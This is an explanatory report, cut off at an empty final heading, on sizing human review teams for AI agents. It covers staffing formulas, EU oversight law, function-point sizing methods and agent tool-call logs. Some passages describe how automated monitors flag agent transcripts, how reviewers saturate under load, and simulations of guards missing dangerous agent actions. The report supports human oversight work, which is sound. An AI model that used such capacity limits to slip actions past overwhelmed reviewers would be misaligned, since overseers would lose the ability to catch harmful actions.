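# Counting the Decisions AI Agents Make in Order to Staff Human Review

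## What has to be counted before reviewers can be hired

Human review of AI agents means having people check what the software has done, or is about to do, on an organisation's behalf. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write code, order supplies and move money, and a single agent can take thousands of actions in a day. People can't check all of them, and most don't need checking. Hospitals and call centres routinely work out how many staff their workload requires, but it is harder to do this for the agent actions that need review because there is no agreed unit of work.

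An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent works as a loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, the result goes back to the model, and the loop repeats. Each request to use one tool is a tool call, which is the smallest unit that most logs record.

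A customer tells a shop's refund agent that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, the courier's delivery record, the refund policy and the customer's earlier claims, then sends €40 back to the customer's card and sends an apology. That makes six tool calls, four of which only read information. The shop cannot easily get the money back, so the payment is a consequential decision, meaning a choice by the agent whose effects outside its own workspace would be hard or impossible to undo if the choice were wrong. The apology might be one too, if it promises something the shop then has to honour.

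Tool calls do not correspond one to one with consequential decisions. If an agent refuses to refund a customer €40 for a cracked kettle, the customer loses money, but the log contains only four lookups and a message, so a tally of payment calls misses the decision. If the agent sends the payment system a list of 300 refunds in one call, the tally counts them as one. Measuring decision volume, the number of consequential decisions of each type in a period, therefore takes more work than adding up log lines.

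### Before, afterwards, or a sample

A person can check an agent's decision at different moments, and the choice changes how many people the shop needs.

When an action needs approval first, the agent waits for a reviewer to approve it. This is the only arrangement that prevents a wrong payment from going out. It also makes the customer wait and requires reviewers to be on shift when requests arrive, so the number of requests in the busiest hour matters as much as the daily total (the purchasing-agent case works through the waiting-line formulas).

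With review afterwards, the agent pays the refund and a person checks it later. This works if the person checks within the reversibility window, the time in which someone can still stop or undo the action without the cost growing. If the shop's bank sends refunds out in one batch each evening, a reviewer who clears the list by late afternoon can still cancel a bad one, so a backlog over lunch does no harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends a related arrangement, in which a person reviews a batch of actions after the agent finishes a logical unit of work, because related actions are easier to judge together.

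Checking a random sample of decisions tells a shop roughly how often its agent goes wrong, but protects few customers from the mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks 200 at random, the reviewer will see about two of the mistakes, and the other 98 will stand. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the sample size, so a shop that grows from 10,000 decisions a day to 100,000 can keep checking 200 and know its error rate about as well as before. If reviewers have to approve a fixed share of decisions instead, their workload grows tenfold as well.

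### The staffing identity

Whichever form of review an organisation picks, the arithmetic underneath is short:

reviewer hours = decisions × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, people review 2% of them, and each review takes 4 minutes. That makes 200 reviews a day, which take 800 minutes, or 13.3 hours. If a reviewer has 5 productive hours in a working day after meetings, breaks and training, the job needs about 2.7 reviewers. Covering holidays and sickness raises that to more than three.

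In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the same relation as a limit, V × L ≤ C, where V is the volume of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, either some items go unreviewed or each gets less time than it needs, and in both cases reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but all three inputs are uncertain.

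The number of decisions that need human review depends on who classifies them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language-model personas, standing in for human reviewers, sort 125 actions by coding agents into safe to run, needing approval, and to be blocked. The cautious persona called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, which leaves either 80 or 38 for a person to deal with. Agreement among all three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan chose hard actions, and trained staff working from one rulebook would probably disagree less. Still, a twofold difference in the count means a twofold difference in the number of reviewers needed, even before accounting for how long each review takes.

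The share of agent activity that gets reviewed varies widely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses AI companies' own disclosures to calculate this share for their internal agents. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs were sent for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts.

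Other systems need people constantly, and an accuracy score is a poor guide to how many. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement, called READY, of how much human review a system needs to reach a set level of reliability. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points needed review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same 76% target. One plausible reason is that review helps only when reviewers check the decisions that are wrong, and two systems can make the same number of mistakes but give very different warning of them.

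Putting these shares into the worked example, with 10,000 decisions a day at 4 minutes each and 5 productive hours per person, shows how much hangs on this one input:

| Share reviewed | Reviews a day | Hours a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 200 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| 29.6% | 2,960 | 197.3 | 39.5 |
| 39.2% | 3,920 | 261.3 | 52.3 |

These percentages would not suit a refund desk, because a coding run or transcript can hold many tool calls and so takes much more work to review than a refund, and because software does the first sorting at the AI companies. That software also creates work for reviewers when it raises false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would send reviewers 10,000 of every million, which would take about 667 hours to review at 4 minutes each.

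Minutes per review are harder to measure than they seem, because items vary and a review includes more than the decision to approve. Naito gives the example of patent examination, where an application with three claims and ten pages makes very different demands from one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Naito divides the time per item into triage (identifying the kind of statement, and so which standard applies), judgement, and response. A planner who times only the approval leaves out the response, which for a wrong refund means cancelling the payment and writing to the customer.

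Measured review times can also mislead. Naito points to evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions cut their hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. An organisation that times its reviewers while they are already overloaded will record short reviews, and may well conclude that it needs fewer people.

These errors multiply. If all three inputs are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the estimate of 2.7 reviewers becomes either 21 or one-third of a reviewer.

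### One weight for harm, another for time

So far every decision has counted the same, but some matter more and some take longer to review. These differences are separate, so each has its own weight. A consequence weight measures how much harm a wrong decision could do, and an organisation uses it to choose which decisions to review. An effort weight measures how much reviewer time and concentration a decision needs, and the organisation uses it to work out how many people the chosen reviews will take.

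A supplier payment of €80,000 may take a minute to check, because the reviewer only has to match the amount to the invoice and the account number to the contract. A ten-line code change may take an hour, because the reviewer has to work out what else in the system depends on those lines. Suppose 100 such payments and 20 such code changes arrive in a day, and the organisation wants a person to review them all. The payments need 1.7 hours and the code changes 20, so the team needs 4.3 reviewers at 5 productive hours each. Payments make up 83% of the items but only 8% of the work. A planner who applied the flat 4 minutes per item from the earlier example would budget 8 hours and 1.6 reviewers, which is too little time to review the code changes properly.

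Staffing by a single "importance" score would cause the opposite problem. It would put most of the staff on payments, because they involve the most money, but reviewing them would take up hardly any of the staff's time.

The identity extends to several types of decision by adding them up:

reviewer hours = Σ (Nᵢ × sᵢ × mᵢ) ÷ 60

Here Nᵢ is the number of decisions of type i, sᵢ is the share of them that people review, and mᵢ is the effort weight, meaning the minutes each review takes. The consequence weight sets sᵢ.

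Choosing consequence weights is a policy decision, and small changes in the weights greatly change how many reviewers are needed. Turan's experiment assigned a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for sending a person a safe action. When the guard was weak on hard cases, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to a person. Turan notes that the 50-to-1 ratio was a chosen value and that a milder one would shift the result. Reid and colleagues sort actions by kind instead of assigning numbers. Automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while a person should still see those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. These groups are easier to agree on, but they give no headcount until somebody counts the actions in each.

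### Agents outpace the people who check them

The question is pressing now mainly because agents work so fast. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must follow agents' intermediate actions and outputs, which are produced faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, and from OpenAI, whose research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Jarmak (2026) remarks in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity for large codebases was scarce even before agents began producing changes.

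*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. With that ten-step limit, an agent that takes 10,000 steps a day needs at least 1,000 interventions a day. At 4 minutes each, they add up to 67 hours of work, which requires 13 reviewers.

If the review load keeps growing, a single round of hiring only delays the point at which it exceeds capacity. Naito shows that when load rises by 30% a year, doubling review capacity once gives a delay of only 2.6 years. Naito's argument concerns places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit and nobody controls the inflow. A company that runs its own agents can slow them down, so it partly chooses how fast its review load grows.

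Overload also makes reviews less reliable. Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which reviewers facing rapid, high-volume work start to trust the automated output instead of forming their own view, and repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex. They say this can go on for a long time before a visible failure. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer" by eroding the skills the job requires. They rely on decades of research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of people using AI. Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. These all take reviewer hours, so an organisation that adopts them has to lower the 5 productive hours in its calculation.

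Turan simulated the effect. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, its capacity, then became 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all 125 let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% under full review.

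As Turan acknowledges, the shape of that result follows from the assumption about tiredness, and no people took part (experiments on approval fatigue are discussed later, with permission prompts). But the assumption is mild in one respect, since real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh. If anything like it holds, the staffing identity is wrong to treat the share of decisions reviewed and the quality of each review as independent, because past some point reviewing a larger share lowers the quality.

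### What European law asks for

Legal requirements for human oversight have begun to imply a staffing level. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

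The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 26(2) requires the organisation that uses a system to designate overseers with competence, training and authority, as VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains.

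None of this binds anyone yet. An amending law of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, applies the high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both lists. It is hard to see how oversight of an agent inside them could count as effective if consequential decisions arrive several times faster than the staff can read them, but the Act doesn't say this explicitly, so whoever enforces it would have to infer it.

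No accepted standard for sizing a review staff has turned up in the law, the research literature or the published scopes of standards being drafted. Two drafts deal specifically with human oversight, but neither scope mentions staffing or workload. Part 3 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a European draft, was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, and DIN gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), reached the ballot stage in November 2025.

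Reid and colleagues come closest to a sizing rule. They advise each organisation to set a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier and period, and to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers when the load exceeds it. They give no figure, but they describe a way to look for one. An organisation can plant known errors in the queue, or replay past cases that somebody has judged with ample time and compare those judgments with what reviewers catch at their normal pace. The load at which the catch rate starts to fall is the reviewer's capacity for that kind of decision.

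## Function points: sizing software from its specification

An organisation that knows how much work its reviewers can handle still has to estimate how many decisions will reach them, and it needs to do so before the agent starts work if it wants to hire in time. Software managers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to decide how many programmers a project needed before anyone had written the program.

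Lines of code were the usual measure of a program's size. Connolley's 1990 MIT master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Function Points Analysis Reliability*, explains why that worked badly. There was no standard for what to include, and one writer listed eleven ways of counting. The same program could also have a very different count in another programming language, so a team that switched to a more compact language would look less productive.

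In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM published an alternative that measures what a program does for its users. He counted the inputs, outputs, inquiries and master files the program would provide, weighted each one, and called the total function points. He gave his reasons four years later in *Measuring Application Development and Maintenance*. The count stays the same whatever technology the programmers use. An analyst can work it out as soon as the external design exists, early enough to help with estimates, and a user with no technical training can check it. By then 17 IBM sites had measured 191 projects totaling 137,000 function points and 830 work-years, or about 165 points per work-year.

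A count of agent decisions would benefit from the same qualities. A refund desk manager may not be able to read code but can still say whether "send money to a customer's card" belongs on the list.

### The standard count

The International Function Point Users Group (IFPUG) took over the rules after its formation in 1986, according to InformIT's *Function Points*. A counter goes through the specification, lists components of five types, and rates the complexity of each as low, average or high. Each combination has a fixed weight:

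| Component | What it is | Low | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Incoming data that adds to or changes stored records | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| External output | A report or message that leaves the application | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| External inquiry | A question that gets an immediate answer and changes nothing | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Internal logical file | A group of records that the application maintains | 7 | 10 | 15 |
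| External interface file | A group of records that another application maintains | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The complexity rating comes from counting too. An external input with at most four data fields that touches at most one file is low. With five to fifteen fields and two files it is average, and with sixteen or more fields and three or more files it is high. The counter then adds everything up to get the unadjusted function points:

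UFP = Σᵢ Σⱼ (Zᵢⱼ × Wᵢⱼ)

Here Zᵢⱼ is the number of components of type i at complexity level j, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from the table.

A refund agent with a slightly simpler job than the one described earlier receives a request, looks up the order and the customer's record, records the refund, tells the payment company to pay, and sends the customer a message. The request has four fields but touches three files, so it is an average input and scores 4. The payment instruction and the message are short outputs, at 4 each. The order and customer records belong to the shop's other systems, so they are two simple interface files at 5 each, and the agent's own refund records are a simple internal file at 7. The total is 29, and 17 of those points come from stored data. That may fairly reflect the programmers' work, but a reviewer would care much more about the payment instruction than any of the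 files.

A final step adjusts the total for 14 general characteristics of the system, such as ease of installation. The counter rates each from 0 to 5 and multiplies the total by 0.65 + 0.01 × (sum of the ratings), a factor between 0.65 and 1.35. The transaction rate is one of the 14 characteristics, but its rating can add at most 0.05 to the factor, or about 1.5 points for the refund agent, however many requests arrive.

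### The COSMIC method

Albrecht's method suited business information systems better than real-time software, such as programs that control machines. An international group called COSMIC designed a method for both. According to *Function Points COSMIC Field Trial*, nearly 40 people from eight countries took part, and the group published version 2.0 of the method in November 1999.

In the introduction to its sizing method, COSMIC defines a functional process as what the software does in response to one triggering event, and breaks each process into data movements of four kinds. An Entry brings data in from a user and an Exit sends data out to one. A Read fetches data from storage and a Write puts data there. Every movement scores 1 point, with no rating for complexity. In its guideline on software requirements, COSMIC (2025) counts other software and hardware as users, along with people, so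 the customer and the payment company's system are both users of the refund agent.

The refund agent has one functional process with six movements. The last column is based on an assumed 10,000 requests a day, of which the agent pays 7,000 and refuses 3,000.

| Step | Movement | Points | Changes anything beyond the agent? | Times a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request comes in | Entry | 1 | No | 10,000 |
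| Agent reads the order | Read | 1 | No | 10,000 |
| Agent reads the customer's record | Read | 1 | No | 10,000 |
| Agent writes the refund to the shop's records | Write | 1 | Yes | 7,000 |
| Payment instruction goes out | Exit | 1 | Yes | 7,000 |
| Message to the customer goes out | Exit | 1 | Yes | 10,000 |
| Total | | 6 | | 54,000 |

The match with the six tool calls in the earlier example is a coincidence. That agent made four lookups and this one makes two, and an incoming request counts as an Entry but not as a tool call.

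The score depends on where the counter draws the agent's boundary. The agent scores 6 if it reads and writes the records directly. If a separate order system holds them, that system becomes another user, so each lookup takes an Exit for the question and an Entry for the answer, and saving the refund becomes an Exit. The agent then scores 8, although the customer would notice no difference. Agents commonly reach data through other systems, so anyone comparing two counts has to check that both use the same boundary.

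### Types and occurrences

Both methods count types of function, regardless of how often each one runs. The refund agent scores 6 whether it handles one request or a million. This suits estimates of development work, because programmers build the refund function only once. But each run adds work for reviewers, so a decision count has to multiply each type by how often it runs.

Choosing what to multiply takes some care. The agent makes 54,000 data movements a day, of which 24,000 change something beyond it. But recording a refund, paying it and telling the customer all follow from one choice, so the shop has 10,000 decisions to consider: 7,000 to pay and 3,000 to refuse. In general,

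decision volume = Σ (runs of function i × consequential decisions per run)

The list of functions supplies the rows of this sum. The frequencies have to come from somewhere else.

COSMIC's count also leaves out the decision. It doesn't measure data manipulation, which is what the software does with data between taking it in and sending it out, because there is no generally accepted way to measure that. COSMIC assumes that each data movement accounts for the processing that goes with it, and considers this reasonable for estimating projects. In the refund agent, data manipulation includes judging whether the customer's story about a cracked kettle is believable. Paying and refusing are two paths through one functional process, so a refusal adds nothing to the score. The score is also the same for a €40 refund and a €4,000 one.

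Albrecht's guideline has a rule that would help separate one type of decision from another. Two inputs count as different types if their formats differ or if the design requires different processing logic for them. A shop could count card refunds and store-credit refunds as two types if the agent applies different rules to them, and as one type if it doesn't.

### How far counters agree

A specification leaves room for judgement about what counts as a separate function, so the result depends on who counts. Connolley had pairs of people at the same company independently size the same real application, using one IFPUG rulebook. Across 29 pairs, counts differed from their pair's mean by an average of 10.3%. For an application of 582 points, the average size in the study, a typical pair of counts would be 522 and 642. Participants averaged 1.3 years of experience with function points and a day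 and a half of formal training.

Low and Jeffery had found much wider disagreement in an experiment that Connolley summarises. They gave 22 experienced counters the specifications of two small programs, and the standard deviation of the counts was 45.5% of the mean for one program and 33.8% for the other. Connolley converts this to a deviation of 23% to 31% on the thesis's measure, and suspects that the counters were not all using the same rules. A shared rulebook probably explains part of the improvement, but Connolley's pairs also shared an employer, so they may have had habits in common that no manual contains.

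Connolley's counters agreed more about the total than about its parts. The average deviation was 12.4% for outputs, 18.2% for inputs, 35% for inquiries and 47.5% for external interface files. The last figure is unreliable because many applications had few or none of these files. According to Connolley, people often agreed that something should count but put it under different headings, so their errors cancelled out in the total.

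That is good enough for estimating a programming project from its total size, but less reassuring for staffing, where each type of decision has its own review time. Suppose two planners both count 100 decisions a day, but one classifies ten of them as one-minute payment checks and the other classifies the same ten as one-hour code reviews. Their estimates of daily review time would differ by almost ten hours.

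Simplifying the rules would make it easier for people to agree, but it could make the counts less accurate. In *Improving Reproducibility whilst Maintaining Accuracy in Function Point Analysis*, de Freitas, Fantinato and colleagues see this risk in existing proposals to make counts more reproducible, which they say oversimplify the standard rules. A rule such as "every payment is consequential" could easily have the same problem. Any two people would apply it identically, but it would send a great many €2 refunds to reviewers.

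### Dated weights and ordinal ratings

Critics have also attacked the weights. *Updating Weight Values for Function Point Counting* (Xia, Ho and colleagues, 2009) points out that Albrecht set them by "debate and trial", from experience with data-processing systems at one company. The weights are more than forty years old. The paper slightly overstates their age when it says they have not been updated since 1979, because Albrecht's 1983 draft has separate complexity levels, which InformIT dates to 1984.

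The thresholds also distort scores. In an example from Xia and colleagues, an internal file with three record types and 19 fields scores 7. Adding one field raises the score to 10, but adding another thirty after that doesn't change it. *A Metric of Software Size as a Tool for IT Governance* (2018) adds that the scale has a ceiling, so an extremely complicated function scores no more than one that barely qualifies as high. It proposes replacing the three levels with a continuous measure.

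Xia and colleagues recalibrated function point weights by training a neural network on data from past projects, and they used fuzzy logic to smooth the thresholds. Together, these changes made effort estimates 22% more accurate on average. An organisation sizing a review team could more simply time a sample of careful reviews for each type of decision and use the averages as its effort weights, repeating the timing when the agent or the rules change.

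A more theoretical objection is that the ratings are ordinal. "Low", "average" and "high" rank components but don't measure the distances between them, so adding them up as 3, 4 and 6 assumes distances that nobody has measured. Wittig, Finnie and Morris (1998), in *Function Points AHP Verification*, acknowledge that function points violate measurement frameworks, citing Kitchenham and colleagues.

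Defenders of function points can point to evidence that the totals predict effort, though the evidence Connolley reviews is mixed. Albrecht and Gaffney found a correlation of at least 0.86 between function points and hours worked on 24 IBM applications. In Kemerer's later test on 15 projects, function points accounted for about 55% of the variation in effort. In Behrens's figures for 1981, individual projects took from 2.1 to 23.4 hours per function point. Function points therefore help predict effort, but an organisation has to find out its own hours per point, and its estimate for a single project can still be badly wrong.

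The ordinal objection doesn't apply to COSMIC, because nobody rates anything, but COSMIC counts a payment the same as a lookup. For review work, minutes are a better unit than points of either kind. Two ten-minute reviews take as long as one twenty-minute review, so a planner can add them. The work values used to pay physicians are a larger attempt to put unlike tasks on one scale of effort. Nobody has established that two decisions with a harm score of 2, on a scale from 1 to 5, are together as dangerous as one with a score of 4, so it is safer to use such scores to rank decisions than to add them up.

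### An agent that can do almost anything

All of this assumes that someone can list the agent's functions. The refund agent has a short, fixed list because its developers gave it a separate tool for each job. Other agents have a shell, which runs whatever command the agent types, or a browser, which can operate almost any website. The next section covers records of what agents do, which show how much of their activity goes through the shell.

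In COSMIC's terms, a shell call is an Exit that carries the command and an Entry that brings back the result, so it scores 2. The score is the same whether the command lists the files in a folder, deletes the customer database or, if the computer holds the right passwords, pays a supplier.

Albrecht dealt with a milder version of this problem in 1983. Some applications let users write their own database queries. Under the guideline, counters should break a major query facility or language down into its separate inputs, outputs and inquiries and count them all, rather than count the whole facility as one inquiry. This is manageable when the designers have specified a limited set of operations. But a shell can run every program on the machine, and the agent can write new ones, so a counter would never finish breaking it down this way.

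A planner could instead list the effects that matter, such as deleting data, spending money, sending information outside the organisation and changing who has access to what. The list would be short enough for a manager to check. But the specification wouldn't show how often each effect occurs, so somebody would have to read the commands or write software to classify them. The planner could also replace the shell with narrower tools. That would make the agent's decisions much easier to count, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it worth having.

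These methods do not fit agents well, even when the agents have narrow tools. The international standard for COSMIC (ISO/IEC, 2011) excludes software characterised by complex algorithms or specialised rules, such as expert systems and self-learning software. A counter can still size the data movements around a language model, as in the refund example, but the standard was not designed to measure the model's judgement, which is what a reviewer has to check.

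### Sizing work on AI systems

The organisations behind functional sizing are working on AI, but mostly to estimate the cost of building it. COSMIC's AI taskforce reports work on measuring the size of AI software, managing AI projects, and evaluating quality (COSMIC, 2025). Its most concrete product is BotCFP, a machine-learning tool that approximates the COSMIC size of a chatbot. Its plans include using language models to size software early and assessing chatbots with a quality questionnaire. The report lists no completed or planned work on counting an AI system's decisions.

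The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), a non-profit that collects data on software projects, reports in *Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning Projects* (2026) that COSMIC's guidance on AI is still at the initial design stage and that neither IFPUG nor Nesma, another standards body, has published counting rules for AI. ISBSG's questionnaire has no category for AI projects. For now, ISBSG advises teams to count what the AI does for the user, such as returning a prediction, classifying a document or displaying a recommendation.

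That advice is fairly close to a list of decision types, because a person could check a classified document. But ISBSG wants the count for other purposes, such as calculating development hours or defects per function point.

Only one of the proposals puts a formula on human review. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, sets out a model of what it costs to develop software with AI agents, adding together the cost of language-model use, human oversight and infrastructure. The cost of review is

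C = Σ (Kᵢ × Dᵢ × W)

where Kᵢ is the number of review checkpoints in task i, Dᵢ is the hours that each checkpoint takes, and W is the reviewer's hourly cost. A separate term covers the human time spent on rework after a reviewer rejects something. Without W, the review formula gives reviewer hours, and it is the staffing identity again with checkpoints in place of reviewed decisions.

El-Ramly sets the number of checkpoints by choosing one of four levels of oversight. A person reviews once per major feature at the lightest level, once per user story (a short description of something a user needs) at the second, every task at the third, and every action at the strictest. The choice depends on the risk, the agent's reliability, the complexity of the task and any regulation, and it greatly affects staffing. Suppose a project has 40 tasks of 25 actions each. Reviewing every task takes 4 hours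 at six minutes per review. Reviewing all 1,000 actions takes 100 hours at the same pace, or nearly 17 hours at one minute each.

These levels specify how often a person checks the agent's work, but not how many of the 25 actions in a task are consequential. If only two are, reviewing every action wastes most of the reviewer's time, and a single review at the end of the task may come too late to stop either of them. ACEM's formula converts function points into tokens, the units of text that language-model companies charge for, rather than into decisions or reviews. El-Ramly has left the model's constants for others to fill in and has not yet tested it on real projects.

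Task size still predicts effort when AI does part of the work. El-Ramly cites a study by Alaswad and colleagues in which 22 developers completed 110 tasks using language models. Story points, a rough rating of size that programming teams assign by consensus, explained 72% of the variation in effort. Adding measures of how people worked with the model, including how much oversight it needed, raised this to 80%. The biggest driver of effort was checking and correcting the output.

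Those developers were working alongside a model, and an agent working alone is less predictable. El-Ramly also cites evidence that the same agent can use up to 30 times as many tokens on one run of a coding task as on another run of the same task. If the number of actions varies even a fraction as much, a planner can't work out from a specification how often each type of decision will occur, and has to measure it from the agent's logs.

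## Agent action logs and tool inventories

Most agent software logs its tool calls, so a company that has run an agent for a few weeks can look up how often the agent takes each action. But the log's thousands of entries vary widely in importance, and someone has to decide which ones a person should check.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from the instructions and conversation around it.

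Claude scored every call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that an action that went wrong would have no consequences, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to be working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records for users averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy.

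A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

### What the 0.8% means for staffing

At 3 minutes each, reviewing all 998,481 calls would take about 50,000 hours. Reviewing only the irreversible ones, about 8,000 calls, would take 400 hours. The sample does not correspond to any one company or period, so the review time per 1,000 calls is more useful than the totals. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 50 hours, and reviewing only the irreversible ones would take 24 minutes.

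A planner should not assume that somebody is already watching 73% of calls and subtract them from the count. When the researchers checked a sample of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the 73% as an upper bound. Human involvement was also lower on harder work, at 67% of calls for highly complex tasks compared with 87% for the simplest.

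The 0.8% figure is less reliable than it looks, because small labelling errors can greatly distort the count of a rare category. If Claude wrongly labelled one in 200 of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for nearly 5,000 of the 8,000. Some of the actions may also not have been real. Anthropic can't tell whether a trade that Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the riskiest-looking calls came from security tests.

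The sample also gives long jobs more weight than short ones. Suppose 100 coding agents each make 100 calls, none of them irreversible, and 100 customer-service agents each make five calls, one of which sends an email. Just under 1% of the 10,500 calls are then irreversible, even though half the agents took an irreversible action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample, which probably pulls the average down. The refund agent at the start made six calls, and two of them, the payment and the apology, were hard to undo. That is a third of its calls, about forty times Anthropic's average of 0.8%, so a refund desk staffed according to that average would have far too few reviewers.

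All the data came from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents built on other models may behave differently. The scores are only good for comparison, because Anthropic let Claude use its general judgement instead of defining each level. A 4 is riskier than a 2 but has no fixed meaning, so a company would need to test a rule such as "review everything above 4" on its own cases first.

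Whether an action can be undone is also an imperfect guide to how much it matters. An email confirming a delivery time cannot be unsent, but it is hardly ever worth checking. If an agent makes a faulty update to a shop's live website, the update can be rolled back, but the shop may lose a day's orders before anyone notices.

A company can estimate what share of its own agent's calls are consequential by having people label a random sample. The sample has to be large. If people label 1,000 calls and find eight consequential ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35% to 1.6%. For an agent that makes a million calls a month, that means 170 to 790 hours of review a month, at 3 minutes per consequential call. Finding 80 in 10,000 narrows the range to 320 to 500 hours, but labelling 10,000 calls with the same care would take 500 hours. It makes sense to exclude calls to tools that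 only read harmless information and sample the rest.

### Calls, sessions or pull requests

So far each tool call has counted as one item, which is a choice, and it affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected the public logs of coding agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A programmer gives the agent a task, the agent works on it in one or more sessions, and the result is usually a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. The logs run from May 2025 to September 2026 and cover 40,565 projects. The same activity can be counted in at least four ways:

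| Unit | Number | Hours to review at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 28,487,431 | 1,424,000 |
| Session | 635,886 | 31,800 |
| Task | 363,624 | 18,200 |
| Pull request | 317,878 | 15,900 |

There are about ninety tool calls for every pull request. Reviewing a call that opens a file would not take the same time as reviewing a whole pull request. But at 3 minutes per call, reviewing all ninety would take four and a half hours, so reviewing the pull request instead would save time unless it took longer than that.

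The pull request is also closer to the decision that matters, which is whether to merge the change into the project. On GitHub, the agent works in a temporary environment, where it can edit a file ten times, break the program and repair it without affecting anyone else before the merge. A reviewer who checked each edit would spend most of the time on drafts.

Some of an agent's actions take effect before any code is merged. Richards and colleagues classify 3.8% of the calls, or about a million, as operations on GitHub itself, such as reading issues and posting comments. A comment is public as soon as the agent posts it. A company that counts pull requests therefore needs a separate count of whatever leaves the agent's workspace another way.

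It also has to allow for repeat reviews. Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories*, followed 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's agent, Copilot. In 58% of them, nobody asked the agent for further work. The others went through a median of two rounds of comments and changes. If a person reviews every pull request once and again after each round, 100 pull requests need about 184 reviews: one each for the 58 that needed no further work and three each for the other 42. Later reviews are probably shorter, since many of the requests in the cases the researchers read closely were small and specific. The 58% may include changes that people reviewed carefully and merged without comment, because the study counted only comments addressed to Copilot.

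### Two meanings of "session"

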